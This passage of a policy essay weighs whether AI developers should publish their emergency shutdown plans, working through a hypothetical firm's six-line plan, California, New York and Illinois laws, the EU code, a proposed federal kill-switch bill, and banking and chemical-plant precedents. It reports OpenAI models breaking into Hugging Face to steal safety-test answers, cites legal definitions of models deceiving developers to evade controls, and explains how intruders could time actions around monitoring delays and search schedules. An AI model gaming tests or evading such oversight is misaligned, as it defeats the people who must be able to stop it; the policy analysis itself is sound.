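Keeping the plan off the public internet would not be enough to prevent this, because developers use their own models for much of their internal work, and a model with access to the company's files could read an unpublished plan. A developer that takes this danger seriously should therefore store the sensitive parts where its models can't reach them. If it keeps the plan in an ordinary shared folder, the concern that models might read it is a poor reason to withhold it from people.

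### Publicity could spoil the response

Publishing a frightening scenario could cause panic, or a rush to leave the service like a run on a bank. According to Larkfield's card, the model will slow to a tenth of its normal speed before it stops. A customer who has read this may treat any slowdown, even one caused by a routine fault, as the start of an emergency and rush to move its work to another company. If thousands of customers do the same, they could overload the substitutes that hospitals need.

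Publishing a plan might also pressure a company to follow it when it shouldn't. Thresholds written in calm conditions may be wrong, partly because models may behave differently in tests than in use, as Somani and colleagues point out. Suppose Larkfield's two-hour limit expires while power companies are using its model to fight off an attack by someone else's model. Shutting Larkfield's model down could do more harm than leaving it on, but the head of safety knows that newspapers will report a broken promise if she waits. The Business Software Alliance raised a related worry that short deadlines for incident reports pull staff away from the emergency.

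A secret plan can be just as wrong as a published one. Publication adds only the embarrassment of departing from the plan, and a company could reduce that by publicly reserving the right to depart from it if the company explains why afterwards. This exception has to be narrow, or the promise becomes worthless. Larkfield might require that its head of safety and head of security both agree to any departure and record their reasons at the time.

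Publishing a plan makes it harder to keep the plan candid. The most useful sentence in it may be an admission, such as "the shutdown took 50 minutes in the last drill and failed in one data centre". Staff who expect the public to read that sentence will soften it, or the company's lawyers will remove it. The company may then end up with a polished plan for the website and a real one for the emergency team. The published plan would mislead anybody who relied on it, and could leave readers worse off than if they knew they had no information.

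California's law lets a developer tell the state about a weakness without making it public. Incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and reports on catastrophic risk from a company's internal use of its models, are exempt from the public records law, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

Companies also worry about what rivals could learn. The Business Software Alliance objected even to independent audits, partly because auditors would see trade secrets and the bill did not protect those included in the required summary to the state. A detailed contingency plan could reveal how a company arranges its computers, how quickly it notices faults and which customers matter most to it. But a rival couldn't build a better model from the six lines on Larkfield's card. It might notice that airlines have no fallback and offer them one, which would help the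 airlines at Larkfield's expense.

### A precise promise can lead to a lawsuit

The legal argument for secrecy is that a company may face a claim that it deceived the public if it publishes a specific threshold or deadline and then misses it. Keeping the plan secret avoids this risk because the company makes no public promise.

In the United States, the main federal rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission enforces it, and its policy statement on deception (FTC, 1983) sets out three conditions:

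1. The company makes a statement, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead. The commission does not have to show that anybody was actually misled.
2. The consumer's interpretation is reasonable. If the company is addressing a particular group, the test is how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.
3. The matter is "material", meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use it. The commission presumes that explicit claims and claims about safety are material.

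Suppose a hospital chooses Larkfield because the card promises to move hospitals to the previous model before any shutdown. In the emergency, Larkfield shuts the model down before moving the hospital. The promise was explicit, it concerned safety, and a reasonable hospital manager would have relied on it. The FTC has also treated failure to perform a promised service as deceptive. If Larkfield had published only "we are the world leader in emergency planning", its lawyers could call this puffery, an exaggeration that ordinary consumers don't take seriously and that the FTC generally leaves alone. A company can therefore reduce its legal risk by replacing a useful promise with a vague boast.

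Vague wording only partly protects a company from enforcement, though. In July 2023 seven AI companies made safety pledges at the White House, and news reports stressed that these were voluntary. A lawyer's note, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023), argued that the Federal Trade Commission could enforce them anyway, even though some were loosely worded, because it judges a statement by its overall impression on an ordinary consumer. The commission had already brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary privacy programmes. States have nearly identical powers under their own laws.

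In a July 2026 draft policy, the commission has since made clear that AI products get no exemption. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* describes the draft, which concerns companies that secretly steer their systems' behaviour, not emergency plans. The International Center for Law & Economics objected that liability ordinarily requires a material statement, omission or promise. After reviewing what the major AI companies had told consumers, it concluded that the commission might have no viable basis for enforcing the draft. If that is right, a company's lawyers have good reason to limit the promises it makes.

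Critics have already used a company's own published safety rules against it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its safety framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". The group could make this accusation only because the framework was public. But the ambiguity did not protect OpenAI from the accusation, and clearer wording might have settled the dispute quickly.

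### What California punishes

The Midas Project relied on SB 53, which goes further than the general law on deception. Section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer approaches "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents", so the law already compels some disclosure about emergencies. But a general description may be enough, without the triggers for a response or the names of the people who decide.

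The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Legislators added the exemption to answer the bill's opponents, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

The good-faith exemption protects companies less than it seems to. Suppose Larkfield promises in its framework to call the government within one hour and sincerely expects to do so, but takes three hours in the emergency. The exemption should cover the statement, because Larkfield did not lie. But Larkfield has failed to comply with its own framework, which an analysis for the California Legislature lists as a separate ground for a civil penalty. If Larkfield had written "promptly" instead of "within one hour", a violation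 would be much harder to prove. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* expected the ban on misleading statements to have a similar effect, by giving companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all.

### Silence is not a safe legal strategy

A developer that keeps its contingency plan secret can still face claims about everything else it has said and done. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a coalition of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI. The letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), describes a days-long intrusion meant to steal the answers to OpenAI's own safety test. The coalition thinks OpenAI may have broken consumer protection and privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Florida has sued, and its complaint contrasts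 OpenAI's public messages about safety with harms it attributes to ChatGPT (PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*). Neither action can depend on a full contingency plan, because OpenAI had not published one. To avoid this kind of claim, a company would have to stop advertising its products as safe.

A written plan can also help a careful company. Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar, argues that tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, largely has to govern AI development while regulation remains weak. He offers a qualified defence of negligence, the part of tort law which bases liability on whether somebody took reasonable care. A company that wrote a sensible plan, rehearsed it and followed it could show a court evidence of care, but one that ignored its plan would have given its opponents evidence that it knew about the danger.

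This reply supports writing the plan down more than publishing it. A company can use a private document to show a court the same care, and the injured party's lawyers can often obtain that document whether or not it helps the company. Secrecy therefore reduces the risk of a deception claim but does little to reduce the risk of a negligence claim, which could cost far more after a catastrophe.

Legislators could remove much of the remaining problem by protecting companies that publish plans in good faith. For example, a law could excuse a company for missing a published deadline if the company had the capacity to meet it, tried to, recorded why it failed and promptly told the regulator. The law should not excuse a company that never rehearsed its plan or knew the plan wouldn't work. California's exemption for honest statements is a start, but it would need to cover honest failures too. It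 also doesn't bind the Federal Trade Commission or other states, so a company that operates nationwide would need a federal law for full protection.

### Why central banks stay vague

Central banks offer a precedent for withholding a plan. A central bank can lend to a bank that has run out of cash, but central banks have often avoided saying in advance which banks they would rescue, a practice economists call "constructive ambiguity".

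One purpose of keeping bank rescue plans secret is to keep banks careful. A bank that is sure of a rescue can take bigger risks, because it keeps the profits if they pay off and somebody else bears much of the loss if they don't. Its lenders also have less reason to check what it is doing. In 1984 a senior US bank regulator, Todd Conover, told Congress that the government would not let the country's eleven largest banks fail, and shares in the banks thought to be on the list rose. The other purpose is to let officials wait until a bank is in trouble to decide whether to rescue it, because its failure might be harmless in a calm year but disastrous in a crisis.

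Vagueness does harm in banking too. The journalist Walter Bagehot argued in 1873 that the Bank of England should make clear beforehand that it was willing to lend, because doubt about this feeds panic. After the US government helped to save Bear Stearns in 2008, many investors expected it to save Lehman Brothers too, and the shock was worse when it didn't. Governments avoid such vagueness with ordinary depositors. The United States publishes the sum it insures, $250,000 per depositor at each bank for each type of account, so that people have no reason to rush to withdraw their money.

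Whether this reasoning applies to AI depends on which part of the plan a customer reads. If a day without Larkfield's model would cost a hospital $2 million and its own backup would cost $50,000 a year, the backup is worth buying when the yearly chance of such a day is above 2.5%.

| What the hospital knows | Its estimate of the yearly chance | Expected loss without a backup | Does it buy one? |
|---|---|---|---|
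| Nothing about the plan | 1% | $20,000 | No |
| When Larkfield would shut the model down | 5% | $100,000 | Yes |
| That, and the promise of the previous model, which it expects to work nine times in ten | 0.5% | $10,000 | No |

The central banks' argument applies to the promise of rescue, which makes the hospital take less care, but not to the shutdown conditions, because a hospital that knows when the service will stop takes more care. The argument could also apply to a customer that lets the model make payments and drops its own safety checks because Larkfield has promised to intervene within 20 minutes. If many customers rely on such promises, Larkfield may hesitate to shut the model down, knowing they are unprepared. It could discourage this reliance by publishing its shutdown conditions while telling customers that it can't guarantee a substitute, or by requiring hospitals to test their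 own backups before they qualify for one.

The argument that secrecy preserves freedom of action is weaker for AI developers than for central banks. Staying vague helps a central bank resist the temptation to rescue too readily. An AI developer is instead tempted to stop too late, because stopping costs it money and lets rivals catch up, and staying vague makes it easier to carry on. A central bank is also a public body that answers to a legislature, while a developer answers mainly to its owners.

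### Who benefits from each reason

| Reason for secrecy | What the public gains | What the company gains |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers and AI systems could use the plan | A response that is harder to defeat | Less damage to its own systems |
| Customers could panic | Substitutes that are still available to those who need them most | Customers who stay |
| A script could be wrong | Better decisions, if the company uses its freedom well | Fewer broken promises to explain |
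| Staff would be less candid | A more honest plan | Less embarrassment |
| Rivals could learn from it | Little | Protection for trade secrets |
| Lawyers could use it | Little, unless the risk would otherwise lead companies to write worse plans | Fewer deception claims |
| Customers could rely on rescue | More customers with their own backups | Freedom to abandon those customers |

Most of these reasons serve both the public and the company to some extent, so a company can sincerely cite the public benefit without mentioning its own. One way to tell which matters more to it is to ask it to show its triggers in confidence to a regulator that can keep them safe. A company that mainly fears criminals should agree, so one that refuses is more likely to be worried about its secrets, its legal position or what the regulator would think of the plan.

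Companies also have a political reason to keep their plans secret, though they are unlikely to say so in public. Curi reports that the first serious harm from unsafe AI would turn an already wary public further against the technology and the people who run it, and that some Democrats already want to pause advanced AI development or ban superintelligence. Publishing a plan for a disaster that executives privately expect would strengthen those proposals. But voters deciding whether to support a pause have a strong interest in knowing what the executives expect.

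## The case for a public outline with confidential details

Much of the disagreement about publishing contingency plans goes away once people discuss particular sentences in a plan. For example, a hospital wants to know whether Larkfield might shut its model down. Larkfield can answer that without revealing the code word that proves a caller is genuine, which a criminal would want.

As a middle position, a developer can publish an outline that gives its commitments, the job titles of the people who can stop a model, and its deadlines for warning officials and customers. It puts in a confidential annex only the details that would lose their effect if people knew them. Banks handle card theft similarly. They tell customers how to report a theft and who bears the loss, but not which pattern of purchases leads the bank to block a card.

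The main argument for dividing the plan is that the public and attackers mostly want different facts. People who want to prepare for a shutdown, or to check afterwards whether a company kept its word, need to know what it promised. They seldom need its phone numbers or alarm settings, the details an attacker could use. Only finding mistakes in the plan clearly requires the detailed procedures, and a few outside reviewers with access to the confidential annex could do part of that work. If this is right, publishing an outline keeps most of the benefit of full publication and avoids most of the danger.

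Under this rule, a developer can't put a failure in the annex just because it is embarrassing. Suppose that Larkfield failed to shut down one data centre in its last drill. An attacker could exploit the fault, so it belongs in the annex until Larkfield has repaired it. After that, secrecy protects only Larkfield's reputation, so the failure belongs in the outline. However, staff who expect failures to be published may describe the next drill less candidly.

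### Redactions can hide a bad plan

The company usually decides what goes in the annex. Suppose Larkfield's outline reads "We will slow the model, withdraw its tools and then [passage removed to protect cybersecurity]". The missing passage might describe a shutdown that staff have practised ten times, or it might be only "decide what to do next". The public can't tell which, and a company with a bad plan has more reason to remove passages.

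A law about redactions achieves little unless it also specifies what the document must contain. Otherwise, a company can write something as vague as "We will respond appropriately," which reveals no secrets and so needs no redaction.

A developer can remove a detail from its published plan and still tell readers what kind of fact is missing, why it was removed, what limits it falls within and who has checked it. Larkfield, for example, could write: "We have removed the number of minutes a severe alarm can last before the plan starts, because an attacker could use it. The number is below 60, and our auditor has seen it."

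Even a good division between public and confidential details can shift over time. If Larkfield reports after each incident when the alarm sounded and when staff acted, a patient reader will work out the 20-minute delay. Larkfield could also weaken its confidential annex without anyone outside noticing, unless it has to announce the change.

### What California makes public

California's SB 53 already divides information roughly this way. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It places its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text reproduced by AGORA lists ten subjects for these companies' published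 frameworks, only one of which is the response to "critical safety incidents".

That term is narrower than it sounds. It covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident
- loss of control that causes death or injury
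- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

The Medicare breach injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so it would count under the law only if the model had deceived OpenAI in the way the last item describes. A company could therefore comply with the law without telling the public how it would handle such a break-in.

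The company may redact whatever is "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. In the published version, it must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for the redaction permits. It must keep the unredacted version for five years.

These grounds for redaction are broader than the middle position allows, because they include trade secrets, which may have nothing to do with whether an emergency measure works. If Larkfield had an unusually cheap way to keep an older model ready for hospitals, it could perhaps redact the method, even though the fallback would work just as well if the method were public.

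The company also judges first which removals are necessary. The law's publication and reporting rules don't require it to send the original to the state, so an official may never compare the original with the published version. Keeping the original for five years should discourage a company from removing something merely because it looks bad, since an investigator might later obtain it. But an investigator who first reads the original after a catastrophe can't help improve the plan in time.

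A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, which partly addresses the worry about quiet changes. But if the changed passage is redacted, readers may learn only that something changed and why the company thinks the change was necessary.

Developers give the state other information in confidence. They have 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Large developers also send the office summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their own models, normally every three months, and the office must restrict these to staff with a specific need to see them. Members of the public can report incidents to the office too,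 so an outsider who gets only automated replies from a company can still reach the state.

From January 2027, the office must publish a yearly report that anonymises and combines information about the incidents it has reviewed. So few companies are large enough to fall under the strictest rules that the report may have to be vague to avoid identifying them.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed an amendment in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment covers the same ten subjects and has almost the same redaction clause (New York State Senate, 2026). However, a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, while a California framework must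 describe how it "approaches" them.

That difference could matter a good deal for emergency plans. In California, a company might only need to write, "We approach incidents by escalating them promptly to senior staff." New York could reasonably ask who those staff are and what they can do. The company could still redact its answer, but readers would then see that it had withheld details and why, instead of seeing only a vague sentence.

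New York's deadline for reporting an incident is also much shorter, at 72 hours. The 72 hours start when the company determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company therefore can't postpone its report because it is still investigating, which was the reason OpenAI gave for its delay in Australia. The reports go to an office in the state's financial regulator and are exempt from the state's freedom of information law.

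Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the third state with such a law and the first to require yearly independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but companies don't have to publish frameworks or hire auditors until 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common model emerging across the three states, with the audit as the most notable addition.

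The audit is the most direct check in any of these laws on how a company chooses its redactions. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, gives auditors the unredacted text of everything the company publishes under the act. The company can make them read it on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other beyond the audit fee, which can't depend on the result.

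Auditors check whether the company has complied with the section of the act that contains the redaction rule, so they can ask whether each redaction was necessary. They also assess whether the company has given senior staff the power to carry out its framework. But they don't assess whether the plan would work. If Larkfield's framework called for a two-hour wait and its staff always waited two hours, the auditors could report full compliance even if two hours was far too long.

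The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. The state also receives a redacted copy, and the Senate's version lets the company apply the same redactions when officials ask to see the report. The auditor may therefore be the only outsider who reads everything.

### The European Union's two versions

In the European Union, by contrast, a regulator gets the full document and the public gets a summary. Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with its AI Act. According to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice*, the safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Its drafters assumed there would be about 5 to 15 of them.

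Under the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign up agree to write a safety and security framework and give it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees their AI models. The AI Act's confidentiality rules cover this information. Companies publish a summary where this is needed to assess or reduce serious risks, but can leave out material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive business information.

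Under this system, a company that hides a bad plan from the public still has to show it to officials. It is less certain that officials would find an emergency plan in what they receive. The framework has to explain who is responsible for managing risk and what safeguards each level of risk requires. It also has to list "trigger points", but these mark when to run extra tests on a model, not when to shut it down. Officials also need time to read what companies send them, and the chairs who led the drafting supported expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff.

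METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a hypothetical company might draw on both the EU code and SB 53 in one document. METR wrote that it did not believe the example would reduce risks to acceptable levels, so a company can come close to satisfying both sets of rules on paper and still be poorly prepared.

### The proposed AI Kill Switch Act

A bill in the US Congress deals more directly with emergencies but would make less of a company's planning public. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill, H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. It would apply to systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing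 to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after a serious incident, and a company that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. Companies would have 15 days to report such incidents. The department would also have to consider requiring graded measures, including a switch to a backup or an earlier version of the model. These closely resemble the measures O'Brien and colleagues proposed.

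The bill gives the department 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down. It doesn't require a company to write a contingency plan or publish one. The public could read how a shutdown should generally work, but not how Larkfield would carry out its own.

Any nonpublic information that a company submitted under the bill would be exempt from disclosure under federal, state and local open-records laws. This protects much more than a redaction does. Suppose Larkfield's incident report contains an emergency phone number and an admission that the shutdown took nine hours. A redaction rule would require Larkfield to justify removing each one, but the bill would exempt both because they were in the report.

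After an order, the company would have to tell users about it as far as practicable, and the department would have to report to Congress on the incident, the company and each action it had ordered. A hospital would therefore learn that its model was stopping only when it was too late to arrange a substitute.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face break-in, among other events. But the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and the break-in began in a test of an unreleased OpenAI model, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. Lieu's office also notes that the Commerce Department had "awkwardly" used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models. A developer should therefore use its outline to tell customers what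 will happen if the government orders a shutdown, as well as what the company might do on its own.

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) objects that proposals for kill switches don't specify who would use them, what they would turn off and when that would be justified. The bill partly answers these questions for the government, and a public outline could answer them for a company.

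In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. If Congress doesn't, someone will have to introduce it again.

Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, could affect the state laws. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed keeping state laws that are more protective than the federal rules, but Broadband Breakfast reports that no revised text had appeared.

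| Law or proposal | What the public can read | Who sees more |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A framework with redactions | The state sees incident reports and risk summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act | A more detailed framework with redactions | The state sees incident reports and risk summaries |
| Illinois's SB 315 | A framework and an audit report, both with redactions | An auditor sees the unredacted framework |
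| EU code of practice | A summary, where needed | The AI Office sees the full framework |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | The government's voluntary standards | The federal government sees incident reports |

### China's national emergency plan

China has published an outline of the government's own response. Its February 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents among the emergencies the state prepares for. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* divides China's emergency system into prevention, warning, response and recovery.

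The American state laws do roughly the opposite. They require companies to describe their response but leave readers to guess what officials will do with a report. A full public account would need to cover both the company's response and the government's, because Larkfield's call to the government duty desk is useful only if someone there knows what to do next. But the Chinese plan covers every kind of national emergency, so a company can't learn from its mention of AI when to stop a model. Readers also can't tell whether a detailed plan for AI exists out of public view, so a government, like a company, can use an outline to hide a lack of preparation.

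### A break-even calculation

A company that divides its plan into public and confidential parts can ask, for each sentence, whether publishing it would raise or lower the chance of an emergency that the company fails to contain. The numbers below are invented.

Suppose Larkfield has a secret plan that works half the time, and faces a 2% chance of an emergency each year. The yearly chance of an uncontained emergency is 2% × 50%, or 1%. Now suppose publishing the plan would raise its success rate to 65%, because hospitals would have backups ready and outsiders would have found mistakes. The plan would then fail 35% of the time.

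Publication might also attract attacks and make emergencies more common. If *q* is the new yearly chance of an emergency, the yearly chance of an uncontained one is 0.35*q*. This stays below 1% as long as *q* is below about 2.86% (1% ÷ 0.35). Publication would have to make emergencies about 43% more common before it did more harm than good.

More generally, let *p* be the chance of an emergency and *s* the plan's success rate under secrecy, and let *q* and *t* be the same quantities after publication. Publication lowers the total risk when

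*q* / *p* < (1 − *s*) / (1 − *t*)

Using this formula requires estimating how much more likely publication would make an AI catastrophe and how much it would reduce the plan's failures, but not how likely a catastrophe is to begin with. Raising the plan's success rate from 90% to 93% allows the same 43% increase in emergencies, because it also cuts failures by 30%. Raising it from 50% to 55% allows an increase of only 11%.

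The 65% success rate has to include any harm that publication does to the plan. If attackers learned enough to avoid the triggers, the rate might fall to 45% despite the better-prepared hospitals. Publication would then help only if it reduced the yearly chance of an emergency below about 1.82%, perhaps by making Larkfield more careful. The calculation also assumes that uncontained emergencies are equally bad in both cases. If publication made the average uncontained emergency 20% worse, the limit would fall from 2.86% to about 2.38%.

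Full publication can pass this test and still be the wrong choice, because an outline might do better:

| What Larkfield publishes | Yearly chance of an emergency | Chance that the plan fails | Yearly chance of an uncontained emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0% | 50% | 1.00% |
| An outline | 2.1% | 40% | 0.84% |
| The whole plan | 2.6% | 35% | 0.91% |

With these figures, publishing the whole plan is better than secrecy but worse than publishing the outline. The extra details reduce failures a little further, but they lead to enough additional emergencies to outweigh that benefit. If they raised the yearly chance of an emergency only to 2.3%, publishing the whole plan would be best, at about 0.81%.

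### Testing the six-line plan

Nobody can measure these chances for a single sentence, but Larkfield can ask who would act differently after reading it. It can then use the answers to sort most of the lines on its card into public and confidential.

| Line | Public outline | Confidential annex |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Start | Larkfield treats a severe alarm as real unless staff show otherwise, and acts within an hour at most | The 20 minutes, and what counts as severity 4 |
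| 2. Authority | Both job titles, and their power to act without the chief executive | Direct phone numbers and identity checks |
| 3. Actions | The order of the steps, and a warning that shutdown may come without notice | The two-hour wait |
| 4. Warnings | The one-hour deadline and the kinds of organisation Larkfield will call | Numbers, code words and where to find them |
| 5. Customers | Who gets the previous model, and the six-hour deadline for a statement | Technical details of the previous model |
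| 6. Evidence and restart | The whole line, with the reviewer's name and paymaster added | Where Larkfield stores the records |

Line 5 has the best case for publication, because a hospital can't test a fallback it doesn't know about. Publishing it also tells attackers that an older model will take over, and they might look for weaknesses in that model beforehand. Larkfield should therefore give the technical details only to the hospitals that need them. The outline should also say that the fallback might fail.

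Publishing line 4 would make its deadline more useful but its code word useless. Larkfield can tell the other developers privately whether they are among the four it will call.

The job titles in line 2 would help journalists and impostors, but Larkfield needs identity checks anyway because its own employees already know the titles. Anyone who distracted the head of safety would gain only 10 minutes before the head of security took over.

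Larkfield can keep the 20-minute limit in line 1 confidential and publish an upper limit of an hour instead. A hospital would do nothing differently if it knew the real number, but an intruder could plan to finish before the time ran out. The one-hour limit still gives outsiders something to check, but staff who took 50 minutes would break the real plan while keeping the public promise, and only someone with access to the annex would know. OpenAI published its own figure of 30 minutes, which lets outsiders hold it to the exact number but also tells an intruder how long a severe alarm might stand.

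Line 3 is the hardest to divide into public and confidential parts, because customers and attackers both want to know the two-hour figure. A hospital has two hours to switch systems, and an attacker might have the same two hours to do damage. If Larkfield warns customers to expect no notice, it can withhold the number without misleading them, but some hospitals will pay for faster backups than they need. Larkfield should let hospitals decide whether faster backups are worth the money, and an auditor should decide whether two hours is too long.

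For line 6, the test supports publishing more than the card contains. Knowing that Larkfield needs an outside reviewer's approval to restart is of little use to an attacker, but the public benefits a good deal from knowing who the reviewer is and who pays for the review, because the approval means little if it comes from someone who depends on Larkfield for work.

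## Do published plans help attackers?

Larkfield's choice of what to keep confidential depends on guesses about which details would help an attacker. Cryptographers have a test for this, which dates from 1883, when the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later advised designers to assume that "the enemy knows the system". Too many people have to know how a system works for it to stay secret, and replacing it after a leak takes a long time. A key is easier to protect because it is short, few people hold it, and its owners can change it in minutes.

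Much of a contingency plan can pass this test. Larkfield's code word is a key, and the company can replace it after a leak. If Larkfield can use machines that an intruder can't reach to cut off its model, the intruder gains little from knowing that it plans to. A plan that would fail if an attacker read it is already at risk, because former employees and contractors know parts of it.

A check is no longer a surprise once people know its date, but a company can often publish the method and keep only the date secret. Suppose Larkfield searches its data centre for unauthorised equipment every Monday, and an intruder needs to leave a device there for five days. An intruder who knows the schedule can install the device on Tuesday and remove it on Saturday without facing a search. If Larkfield instead uses a random draw each morning, with a one-in-seven chance of a search that day, it does the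 same amount of searching on average. But the intruder's chance of avoiding a search for five days falls from 100% to (6/7)⁵, or about 46%. Larkfield can publish this rule as long as it keeps each morning's result secret, like a key.

The 20-minute delay on Larkfield's card is harder to fix, because an intruder who knows it can plan around it. Larkfield could instead slow the model as soon as the alarm sounds and restore its speed if the alarm proves false. Knowing the delay would then help an intruder much less, but customers would suffer more interruptions, and a criminal could cause them by setting off false alarms.

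### The chemical-plant estimates

In the late 1990s, American officials had to decide whether to publish chemical plants' accident plans, which terrorists might use. A chemical release in Bhopal, India, had killed more than 3,000 people in 1984. After that and several large accidents in the United States, Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990 to require plants holding large quantities of dangerous chemicals to write public risk management plans. Each plan covered the plant's emergency response and estimated how far the worst release could spread and how many people lived in its path. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relied partly on that publicity to make the plants safer, instead of ordering specific new safety measures, according to its *Assessment of the Incentives Created by Public Disclosure of Off-Site Consequence Analysis* (2000).

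The EPA intended to put the plans online in a searchable database. The FBI and the CIA feared that terrorists would use the worst-case estimates to choose targets, and in late 1998 the EPA decided not to post those estimates (Los Angeles Times' *EPA Won’t Post Chemical Casualty Data on Internet*). But anyone could still have requested an electronic copy under the Freedom of Information Act and posted it.

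*Internet Posting of Chemical “Worst Case” Scenarios* (House Committee on Commerce, 1999), the transcript of a February hearing, shows how little evidence either side had. Robert Blitzer, a former FBI counterterrorism official, warned that posting the scenarios online could give somebody in Beirut significant targeting information. When a member of Congress asked whether much of that information was already online, he said he didn't know. Timothy Gablehouse, who chaired a local emergency planning committee in Colorado, wanted to compare plants across the country, partly to check whether companies gave the same account everywhere. Being able to compare plants so easily would also have helped a terrorist.

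In 1999, Congress passed the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act*, which exempted the estimates from freedom-of-information requests for at least a year. Before setting permanent rules, the president had to assess how much posting them would increase crime and how much disclosure would reduce accidents.

In its assessment, the Department of Justice (2000) called the risk of terrorists trying to cause a chemical release "real and credible". It thought the estimates would offer "one-stop shopping" for targets among 15,000 plants, and that online access was the most dangerous kind because readers could stay anonymous. The EPA, however, concluded that disclosure would probably lead to far fewer and milder accidents. Plants had reported about 1,900 serious accidents in five years, with 33 deaths and 8,300 injuries. The agency also cited its public register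 of toxic emissions. Reported emissions had fallen 43% since 1988 while industrial production rose 28%, though publicity was only one of the likely causes.

The Department of Justice and the EPA then had to write a joint rule, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements; Risk Management Programs Under the Clean Air Act* (2000). They admitted that they lacked the data to estimate how many deaths any approach would prevent or cause. They restricted online access to the estimates anyway, reasoning that a deliberate release would probably do much more harm than an accidental one, and that the danger from posting the estimates would begin at once, whereas plants would take time to become safer. They knew of no successful attack of this kind in the United States, but law enforcement had stopped two plots.

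Critics objected that much of the information was already public. One pointed out that a terrorist could also use baseball schedules and stadium capacities. The agencies replied that a skilled person could work out similar estimates, but only with a lot of effort, and that nobody had assembled them for the whole country. So they worried less about any single fact than about a complete, searchable collection that a stranger could use anonymously.

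Under the rule, the public could read online about each estimate's assumed wind speed, the concentration of the chemical and the plant's safety systems. They had to visit one of at least 50 federal reading rooms to learn the chemical's name and quantity or the number of people at risk. Visitors could look up ten plants a month anywhere in the country, as well as those that threatened the area where they lived or worked. They could take notes but not make copies.

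The agencies also created an online tool that let people check whether a particular address might be in danger, without showing them the estimate itself. Larkfield could build a similar tool, where a hospital could enter the name of its software supplier and learn whether a shutdown would affect the hospital. Larkfield would then not have to publish a list of everyone who depends on its model.

### What happened to the restrictions

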